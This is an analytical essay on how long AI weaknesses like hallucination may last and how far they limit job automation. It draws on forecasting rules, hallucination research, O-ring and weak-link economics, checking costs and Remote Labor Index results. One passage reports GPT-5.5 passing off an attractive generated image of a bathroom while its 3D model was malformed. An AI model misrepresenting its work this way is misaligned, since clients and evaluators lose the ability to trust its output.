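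The physicist Carlton Caves thought the rule was badly overrated. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he pointed out that it would give a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. He also found a flaw in the argument about the Wall. Gott knew when it went up, and learning the age of something only rules out lifetimes shorter than that age. The chances of longer lifetimes depend on what the forecaster already believed. Caves concluded that the rule makes sense only for something with no known time scale.

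Hallucination may come close to that, but even its starting date is debatable. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, recommends trying several plausible dates. Researchers were already writing about hallucination in automatic summaries in 2020, and counting six years from then would raise the two-year figure from 67% to 75%. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would lower it to 64%. The decision to count years at all affects the forecast much more than the choice of starting date.

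### Effort

The amount of work done on a problem varies from year to year. A commenter on *An in-progress experiment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that tests Laplace's rule on mathematical conjectures, asked whether mathematicians had in any sense tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882. AI has the opposite problem, because far more people and computers are put to work on it each year than the year before.

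Gott's rule can use effort instead of time. If developers have spent effort *E* on a weakness so far, the chance that it survives a further amount *e* is *E*/(*E* + *e*). Suppose cumulative effort grows by a factor *g* every year. After *n* more years the total is *gⁿ* times as large, so the chance of survival is

*g*^(−*n*)

With *g* = 1.77, the chance that the weakness lasts another year is 56%, and the chance that it lasts two is 32%. Switching from years to effort cuts the two-year forecast from two in three to about one in three, with no new information about the weakness itself.

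The formula also no longer depends on the weakness's age. When effort grows exponentially, each year adds the same proportion to all previous effort, so an old weakness is no more likely to last another year than a young one. The hazard rate is therefore constant at about 0.57 a year, which gives a half-life of about 15 months.

The value of 1.77 is an assumption. AI companies don't publish what they spend on reducing hallucination, so a forecaster might take such a figure from the growth of their total spending. But most of that money goes on data centres, which also serve customers. Some of it reduces hallucination indirectly, since larger models know more facts. However, a forecaster who used total spending would get the same 32% for every weakness, even one that nobody was working on. Consistency between runs may be an example, since little effort may have gone into improving it.

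Doubling the spending also doesn't double the number of new ideas. Ten teams trying the same fix don't make ten separate attempts, and people usually try the most promising ideas first. On the other hand, a bigger computer can make an old idea work for the first time. The number of experiments aimed at a weakness would be a much better measure than dollars, but outsiders can rarely find it out. The effort-based figure is most useful as a warning that Gott's rule, applied to years, may overestimate how long a weakness will last in a field growing this quickly.

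### Easy and hard weaknesses

Both versions of the rule ignore how weaknesses differ. Suppose half of them yield to current methods at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and the other half never do. After four years, only e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the easy ones remain, together with all of the hard ones. The chance that a surviving weakness is hard is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 88%

The average hazard rate has fallen from 0.25 a year to 0.06, much as it seemed to fall in Zhao's mix of easy and hard tasks. Ord calls this process winnowing. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces the mathematics to a 1963 paper by Frank Proschan, who was studying air-conditioning failures on jet aircraft.

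In this example, a weakness that has lasted four years has a 92% chance of lasting two more, but "never" here means never with current methods. Four years of failure show that those methods don't work on the weakness, but give very little evidence about whether a different method would.

Suppose a new training method arrives tomorrow and ends both kinds of weakness at a rate of 0.5 a year. The weakness still has an 88% chance of being a hard one, meaning one the old methods couldn't fix, but its chance of lasting two more years is now 37%, the same as for a weakness that appeared yesterday. If the new method works on only half of the hard weaknesses, the chance is 65%. Something similar happened with the ARC puzzles when reasoning models arrived.

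| Assumption about a four-year-old weakness | Lasts 1 more year | Lasts 2 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, counting years | 80% | 67% |
| Gott's rule, effort growing 77% a year | 56% | 32% |
| Half easy, half impossible with current methods | 95% | 92% |
| The same, after a new method that works on half of the hard ones | 78% | 65% |
| The same, after a new method that works on all of them | 61% | 37% |

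The estimated probability that the weakness will last another two years ranges from 32% to 92%, depending on the assumption used, and four years of survival can't show which assumption is right. The estimate depends heavily on how often new methods arrive. A constant hazard rate of 20% per year for a method that immediately removes the weakness would lower the 92% to 62%. The record of a single weakness contains almost no information about that rate.

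### How long open problems last

Mathematics has the best records of how long people take to solve hard problems. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an AI Impacts study by Bergal, used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate the share still unsolved at each age. The results fit a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 1.2% chance of being resolved in the next two years.

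Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, examined 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled. They estimated a constant rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. They then gave a 41% chance that someone would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024. (It asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.)

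That 41% is an example of how easy it is to misuse a constant hazard rate. It matches 1 − e^(−0.01 × 53), the chance of a solution within 53 years of Stephen Cook posing the problem in 1971. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, so only the remaining 12 should count, which gives about 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but the formula gives 41% without that adjustment. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

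A half-life of a century would be a poor assumption for hallucination. The data come from Wikipedia's list of famous conjectures, and a conjecture settled within a month rarely becomes famous. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many problems solved within a few years or decades are missing. They also warn that the growing number of mathematicians hides the true distribution, and that other curves fit about as well. More importantly, a proof has to be complete, while a chatbot may be good enough for a job if it is right 99.9% of the time. Bergal suggests using the data only for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

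Recent events in mathematics are probably more relevant, because they show what a new method can do to old problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its then unreleased Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians described such results as a phase transition in what AI can do. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved a problem at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). Because people chose which successes to report, we can't estimate the new hazard rate from these cases, but the old rate is clearly out of date for at least some problems.

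A 2023 post on the blog Measure is unceasing sets out a fairer test of Laplace's rule. The plan was to count how many conjectures from a fixed list had been resolved after three, five and ten years, and to trust the rule less if the number fell outside a 99% range. A burst of AI proofs could push the number outside that range, and nobody could have foreseen that burst from records of past waiting times.

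### Why models hallucinate

Knowing the cause of a weakness could help a forecaster anticipate a change like this. The best-known account of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. It divides the problem between the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and post-training then turns this base model into a useful assistant.

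They prove that a base model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if everything it read was true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, with the false ones picked at random. Any base model can take this test. Count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. If the model misclassifies a share *m* of the statements, the share of falsehoods in the text it generates is at least

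2*m* − *v*/*f* − *δ*

Here *v* is the number of valid statements it could make, *f* is the number of false ones, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. For birthdays, *v*/*f* is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. *δ* is usually small too, because pretraining rewards a model for matching how often things occur in its training text. So a base model that can't tell real birthdays from false ones will make up a lot of false ones.

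The bound is simple for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This draws on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text left out, and the model can only guess at those.

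Other errors have different causes and can last for very different lengths of time. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 every time. Part of the cause is that the model processes words in chunks, which also made image generators misspell signs. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells out the word and reliably finds one D. Reasoning fixes the wrong letter count but not a wrong birthday, though a user would see both as the same fault.

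Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that guesses at 80% confidence loses an average of one point (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

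The 2025 SimpleQA results show how much the scoring matters. o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, and GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22%. But subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives o4-mini a score of −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

The proof about base models is stronger than the account of post-training, because Kalai and colleagues don't train the same model under both scoring systems to see whether the hallucinations go away. Companies can also write their own tests, so public leaderboards can't be the only reason for the problem. The account does have some support, since GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This suggests that the base model had useful information about its own uncertainty and that later training made some of it harder to use.

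### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

If hallucination were inevitable, no change in scoring could end it. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that language models can't learn every computable function, meaning every rule a program could follow. They conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives an easy-to-follow version of the argument. It numbers all possible models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and numbers all possible questions the same way. It then defines the right answer to question 0 to be different from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 to be different from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, whatever its size or training.

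This works because the proof chooses the true answers so that every model gets something wrong, whereas facts such as people's birthdays weren't chosen that way. The result also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens it to show that every model errs on infinitely many questions, but such errors can still be extremely rare. For example, a program that failed only on powers of two would fail on infinitely many numbers, but on just 20 of the first million.

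The proof doesn't apply to a system that can decline to answer, as long as "I don't know" never counts as an error. It works by contradicting the model's answer, and a model that always declines gives no answer to contradict. Kalai and colleagues offer a slightly more useful example, a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers and declines everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

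The proofs imply that no program can answer every possible question correctly, so one that never makes a mistake must leave some questions unanswered. That would hardly matter to a company whose files contain the answers to nearly all its questions. But in practice, a system with broad knowledge has to judge when to decline to answer, and it may judge badly. Researchers would have to measure how often it does.

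Looking things up helps in another way, by supplying many of the facts that appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn. These are the facts the birthday bound concerns. A model with a search engine still can't answer everything, but it no longer has to guess the birthday of a minor politician. Kalai and colleagues caution that search doesn't fix miscounted letters, and that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

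Some proofs also define hallucination in a way that few users would. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of documents a model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate if it produced a true statement that wasn't in Wikipedia.

These theorems apply equally to a model that is wrong 30% of the time and one that is wrong once in a million answers. They are a good reason to doubt a promise of zero errors but have almost no bearing on whether a law firm will still be checking citations in 2028.

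### When the cause matters more than age

Caves gives an example of when to ignore age. A prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and that it has been running for 20. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a one in three chance of surviving another 40 minutes, even though the timer will release the gas in ten. Knowing the mechanism is more useful than knowing the age here because the mechanism supplies a time scale.

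Knowing the cause of a problem usually doesn't provide a remedy. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in 2023. An estimate of how long a weakness will last should give its cause more weight than its age only when the cause points to a remedy that developers can apply now, preferably one that early results show is working.

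Short factual questions meet that standard, because developers can reward a model for declining to answer, and the SimpleQA results are an encouraging early sign. If hallucination on these questions has lasted four years because scoring rewarded guesses, its persistence reflects bad incentives rather than technical difficulty, and Gott's 67% is probably too high. One can adjust it by treating 67% as odds of two to one that the weakness lasts. If the new evidence is three times as likely for a weakness that is about to end as for one that isn't, the odds become two to three, or a 40% chance that it lasts. The factor of three is a guess, but stating it lets others dispute it.

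The case for departing from the 67% is much weaker for long research reports, because their errors have more causes and rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" doesn't obviously fix them. An employer who needs almost every claim to be right will probably have to keep checking these reports for two more years.

Failures on long tasks also have several causes. In a simple addition task, thinking before answering removed one of them, the tendency to repeat earlier mistakes. But removing one cause ends the weakness only if the others are small, and nobody has published a breakdown of the causes for day-long office work. Until someone does, the measured growth in time horizons is a better guide than theory or the age of the weakness, because it shows how fast failures are declining.

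## How far can one remaining weakness hold back the automation of jobs?

Even if employers still have to check AI's long reports in 2028, they may need far fewer people to produce them. In standard economic models, a task that AI can't do limits output, but that limit can be many times what people produced before. If a person is kept only to catch AI's errors, a small gain in reliability may be enough to make that person unnecessary. AI is also improving quickly at real work. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a client's standard in October 2025, and 41.3% by November 2026.

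### O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because an O-ring, a rubber seal, failed in the cold. The Scaffold's *The work that remains*, a newsletter article, points out that this made the flight a total failure even though 99% of the parts may have worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the same idea. A firm carries out *n* tasks, each with a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the value of its product is proportional to

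*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If nine tasks are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the product is worth half as much as a perfect one, and further effort on the other nine will not raise its value.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who no longer has to do one task can spend more time on the others. Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, the quality of each is the number of hours spent on it divided by eight, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day evenly gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task with a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend all day on the other. Output rises by 60%, to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, although the machine is worse at its task than the worker was.

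In this example, the firm should hand over the whole task as soon as the machine's quality passes 0.25. The product then can't improve until the machine does, but the firm is still better off accepting this new bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb find that automation happens in jumps like this even when machines improve smoothly, and that it is sometimes profitable only if a firm automates several tasks together. They also find that workers' income can rise when machines do part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They therefore expect forecasts to overstate job losses when they are based on the average share of a job's tasks that AI can do.

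### The ceiling on output

Kremer's formula fixes how much one bad task costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more flexible one, in which firms can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of the others. With *N* equally important tasks, a simple version is

*Y* = [ (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ^((*s*−1)/*s*) ]^(*s*/(*s*−1))

*Y* is output, *y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i*, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. When *s* is close to 0, output roughly equals the amount of the scarcest task, just as a factory with four wheels can finish only one car however many engines it has. For any *s* below 1, every task is a weak link, meaning that no amount of the other tasks can make up for leaving it out.

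Suppose people do all the tasks at first, with one unit of labour on each, so that *Y* is 1. Machines then take over a share *a* of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. The exponent (*s*−1)/*s* is negative, so an infinite *y* contributes zero, and those tasks drop out of the sum. The workers move to the remaining tasks, which now get 1/(1 − *a*) units of labour each. Output becomes

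[ (1 − *a*) × (1/(1 − *a*))^((*s*−1)/*s*) ]^(*s*/(*s*−1)) = (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *s*))

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, *s* near 0 | Ceiling, *s* = 0.3 | Ceiling, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the old output | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The middle row fits both the claim that the last 10% of tasks will hold AI back and the claim that AI will transform the economy. A tenfold rise in output would be enormous by today's standards, but tiny compared with what would be possible if the last tasks were automated too.

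The formula assumes that workers can move freely to the tasks that remain. If no workers can move, each of those tasks keeps its one unit of labour, and the exponent changes to −*s*/(1 − *s*). Automating 90% of tasks then adds almost nothing to output when *s* is near 0 and multiplies it by only 2.7 when *s* is 0.3. A firm whose programmers can't learn to deal with customers is closer to this case.

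Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for *s*. They base it on studies of how easily machines and labour replace each other, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model those values are upper limits for *s*. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew immensely. We would expect such a fall if more computing can't make up for a shortage of everything else. But this evidence comes from industries and whole economies, so it doesn't establish *s* for a particular job. In some jobs, clients would accept a much cheaper product with a part missing, which has the same effect as a higher *s*.

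In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual US growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, simulated income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimates of past automation come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of weak links.

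Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this emphasis on weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones with a forecast of at least 30% annual growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects automation to happen sooner. The table suggests that timing matters more than *s*. With 90% of tasks automated, raising *s* from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling almost fourfold, while keeping *s* at 0.3 and automating nine-tenths of the remaining tasks lifts it 27-fold.

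### Physical tasks and the number of jobs

The cost of robots, rather than hallucination, may hold back the last tasks to be automated. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that language models or today's robots could do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. Robots could do 34% of working hours, mostly in limited settings. But they cost less than people for only 0.3% of tasks, and if prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

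If language models and robots were free and could together do all 80%, output at *s* = 0.3 could rise to at most ten times its old level. Without robots, language models could do the work that takes up about 46% of working time, assuming no overlap between the two, and output could rise to at most 2.4 times its old level. The price of robots could therefore hold back the economy a great deal even if language models made no more mistakes.

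Some economists also disagree about whether the human-only share, the fraction of tasks that AI can't yet do, will ever reach zero. Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model assumes that enough computing power can replace people at everything, so labour's share of income eventually disappears. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows that workers would keep a fixed share of income if machines could never do one essential physical task. In Bara's numerical example, machines can eventually do everything, but automating physical work takes about 92 years, while automating mental work takes under 12. That gap depends on his rough guess that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work.

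A lasting human task also doesn't guarantee that most people in an occupation keep their jobs. If people keep 10% of the work and *s* is near 0, one worker can produce what ten did before. Suppose the price also falls to a tenth. If sales don't grow, only one of the ten jobs remains; if they roughly triple, about three remain; and if they grow tenfold, all ten remain. A forecaster may therefore be right that AI will be unable to do some part of a job but badly wrong about employment in it.

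### What it costs to check

When AI hallucinates or makes other errors, people's remaining work is usually checking. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 30 minutes to check, and an undetected error does as much damage as losing 600 minutes of work. For simplicity, suppose also that AI costs nothing to run, people make no mistakes, and the checker finds every error and redoes those tasks by hand. If AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average time spent or lost per task is 60 minutes by hand, 30 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes with AI and a check, and 600(1 − *p*) minutes with AI and no check.

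| AI success rate | By hand | AI with a check | AI unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 120 |
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 94.4% | 60 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 99% | 60 | 30.6 | 6 |

Below 50%, the firm should ignore the AI. Between 50% and 94.4%, it should use the AI and check everything. Above 94.4%, it's cheaper to accept occasional errors than to pay someone to look for them.

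This threshold can turn a gradual improvement into an abrupt replacement. If the AI starts with a 20% error rate and developers halve it every year, human time per task falls from 42 minutes to 36 in the first year. By the end of the second year, the error rate is 5% and the firm no longer needs anyone. A forecaster who followed only the hours worked would have seen them fall by 14% and then to zero, even though the AI's error rate halved in both years.

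The threshold depends heavily on what an error costs. If *c* is the cost of checking, *h* the cost of doing the task by hand and *E* the cost of an error, unattended use is cheaper than checking when the error rate is below

*c* / (*E* − *h*)

The required success rate rises to 99.5% if an error loses 6,000 minutes instead of 600, and to 99.95% if it loses 60,000. The same model could therefore replace someone who drafts product descriptions years before it replaces someone who drafts contracts.

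Real checkers miss some errors, which makes checking less useful. If they catch 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's success rate is between about 82% and 93%. If they catch only half, checking is never worthwhile, and the firm should switch straight from human work to unattended AI once the success rate reaches 90%. Poor checking therefore delays the firm's first use of AI but also leads it to remove people from the work sooner.

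A model that could point out its own doubtful results would save time even without becoming more accurate. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time and flags a fifth of its results, which contain 80% of its errors. Checking only the flagged results takes an average of 6 minutes per task, redoing the errors found takes 4.8, and the missed errors add 12. The total is 22.8 minutes, compared with 36 if every result is checked. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents were poor at this kind of flagging, so improvement here is worth watching for.

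### How firms reorganise around a weakness

A firm can let AI do several steps in a row and check only the final output. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call this a chain. They describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could let AI do the three middle steps and check only the draft. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, so the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that everything comes out right.

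Firms may give AI a step that people do better, because one check can cover several steps. Suppose a person takes 25 minutes to do an analysis and 60 minutes to write the report. AI succeeds at the analysis 90% of the time and at the report 95% of the time, and checking its work takes 30 minutes whether it does one step or both. The analysis alone takes less staff time by hand, since using AI would require 30 minutes for the check plus an average of 2.5 for repairs. Doing the analysis by hand and giving AI only the report takes an average of 25 + 30 + 3 = 58 minutes. If AI does both steps, it succeeds 85.5% of the time, and the average is about 42 minutes even if a person redoes both steps after every failure. Giving AI both steps would still take less staff time if it succeeded at the analysis only 71% of the time.

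A weakness can hold back automation more in the middle of a workflow than at the end. If the weak step comes last, the firm can run everything before it as one chain, whereas a weak step in the middle may split the chain in two and require a second check. If a workflow has six steps that AI can do, one check may cover all six when they're next to each other, but the firm needs six checks if human steps separate each one from the next.

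Demirer and colleagues also find that better AI may have little effect on a firm's costs until longer chains become worthwhile. The best arrangement then changes abruptly. In the long run, firms can redraw jobs too. Broader jobs need fewer handovers but require workers with more skills, who cost more. AI lowers the cost of both handovers and skills, so the theory doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

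To test the idea, the researchers combined a US database of occupations with ratings of what AI can do and records of how people use Claude. People used AI for consecutive steps much more often than would be expected by chance. They were also more likely to use AI for a similar step when they used it for the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of AI-suited steps, those where the steps were scattered used AI less. A language model put the occupations' tasks in order, which could have biased the results, but the researchers found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had ordered. These patterns are correlations, so they don't prove that the effort of checking causes them.

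The weakest assumption, at least for hallucination, is that checking a report takes the same effort no matter how many of the earlier steps AI has done. A reader can spot a muddled paragraph in the draft, but a figure that AI invented while fetching the data may look normal. Finding it could mean going back to the source, which is much of the work that automating those steps was supposed to save.

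### Is checking the real bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will spread across the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result doesn't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. AI can then produce far more than people can afford to check, so human checking becomes the scarce input.

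If a worker must spend 30 minutes checking each result in the one-hour task, output per worker can at most double, even if AI does all the other work. A tenfold increase would require checks of six minutes or less. Catalini and colleagues think the supply of good checkers could shrink, too. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops training the people who would later do the checking. Senior experts also reduce the supply when they turn what they know into training data for their replacements.

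Firms might also respond to the shortage by checking too little. If an error loses 600 minutes but customers bear half of that loss, a firm will stop checking once the AI's success rate reaches 87.5%, instead of 94.4%. A weakness can then do more harm even though it holds back automation less.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast checking costs are changing. Biology doesn't fix these costs, although the paper's model assumes it does. Chains reduce the number of checks, and automatic tests can replace some of them. A firm can also check one result in ten, which is enough to estimate an error rate but leaves most errors uncorrected. The argument is strongest for work such as strategy or design, which has no automatic test and where recognising a good result takes expertise.

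### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on whether AI can produce finished work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test by the US non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test consists of 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans, logos and data analysis, that 358 freelancers had done through the hiring platform Upwork. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and it passes if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

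| Date | Best model | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the test's leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so much of the latest jump depends on a single model. The Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months, but that can't continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

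Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the changes made for the July results. Agents got a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the test more realistic, but they also mean that the models themselves improved by less than the scores suggest.

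A score of 41.3% can already be useful. Having a person check the AI's work and redo the failures saves labour whenever the success rate *p* is greater than *c*/*h*, the time to check divided by the time to do the job. If a client can check an 11.5-hour project in one hour, any success rate above 9% saves labour, and 41.3% cuts the average human time from 11.5 hours to under 8. However, running the AI can cost more than the labour it saves. Excluding the cost of checking, spending the full $150 on an AI attempt at a $200 project and hiring a freelancer after each failure would cost an average of $267. With a $50 attempt, the average would be $167.

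The failures in this test point to limited skill and unreliable execution. Scale Labs analysed failed projects from an early round and found that 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example because a house changed shape between two views. A project could have several faults. Hallucination isn't a separate category, perhaps because animations and floor plans contain few factual claims. But in one recent failure that somewhat resembles hallucination, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed.

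Catching that trick required opening the 3D file, and AI judges are bad at this sort of inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The inflated pass rates support Catalini and colleagues' warning about using AI to check AI, because an AI worker and an AI judge that can't operate professional software will miss the same faults.

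The index also casts doubt on using time horizons to forecast which jobs AI will take over. In the July results, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. Few projects had succeeded by then, so a weak relationship between length and success would have been hard to detect. Still, on mixed office work, the type of task seems to matter more than how long it takes.

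Even a score near 100% wouldn't mean AI could replace freelancers entirely, because the test leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or long-term follow-up. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs.

Epoch AI's test of models on its own work comes closer to a job, because the models had to gather context and use the group's tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's scoring guide. No model met the standard for employees, even when Hong tested newer ones. These results fit Kremer's theory well, because a research plan that is two-thirds right is worth less than two-thirds of a finished one to a manager who has to find and fix the rest.

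Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, is more positive about it in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. He adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. If he's right, other bottlenecks may already be replacing hallucination in the work he tried, though a few demonstrations can't establish an error rate.

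### What employers report

Evidence from inside companies suggests that incentives and organisation hold back automation more than unreliable AI does. Three economists at Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including dental practices, hauliers, law firms and investment funds. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study, only two of the companies had eliminated a job completely because of automation. Two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and ten had hired people because of it, mostly to introduce and support AI systems.

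Nine companies had cut back on contractors, including one financial firm that dropped well over a hundred overseas data processors and developers. Contractors' work tends to be easy to describe and hand over, like the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Employees often do such work too, but they combine it with other tasks. The cuts therefore fit the weak-link models, although contractors are also easier to let go.

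Several obstacles had little to do with what AI can do. Projects ordered by management often stalled because they needed help from experts who did not want to build their own replacements. Some software that companies had bought was obsolete within months because newer models surpassed it. One manager complained that AI saved staff ten hours a week but they spent the time walking their dogs, so the employer gained nothing from the work AI had done.

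The companies that gained most had given employees responsibility for whole processes and moved people whose work AI had taken over to tasks it couldn't yet do, such as dealing with customers. The ceiling formula assumes that workers move in this way, and the difference between these companies and the rest suggests that much of the gain depends on it. But all 58 companies were Anthropic customers and the sample wasn't random, so the counts can't be applied to American business as a whole.

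Higher demand for work may explain why some expected job losses haven't happened. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. These findings could mean that clients attempt more work when it gets cheaper, or just that clients with big projects are more likely to ask for AI. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI creates work.

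In a newspaper column, *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, the economist Luis Garicano points out that US unemployment is 4.1%, only half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out. That is good evidence against mass job losses so far, but it shows little about the cause. Unemployment could be low because AI still makes too many mistakes, because companies are slow to reorganise, or because they are cutting future hiring instead of current staff.

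The jump in Remote Labor Index scores should help separate these explanations. If poor-quality work was the main thing stopping companies from replacing contractors, they should replace them much faster in 2027 than in 2026, starting with audio, image and report-writing projects, where AI does best. If contractor numbers hardly change even though a model can finish 41% of such projects, slow adoption, the cost of checking or growing demand probably matters more than the remaining errors.

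## Will these weaknesses hold back the automation of AI research?

An AI company that automates its own research is both the seller and the customer, whereas freelancers lose work only when their clients decide to use AI. The company can try a new model before anyone else, see where it fails on the company's own work and train the next version on those failures. It also has less trouble with reluctant staff, since automating research is often the stated goal. OpenAI, for example, wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

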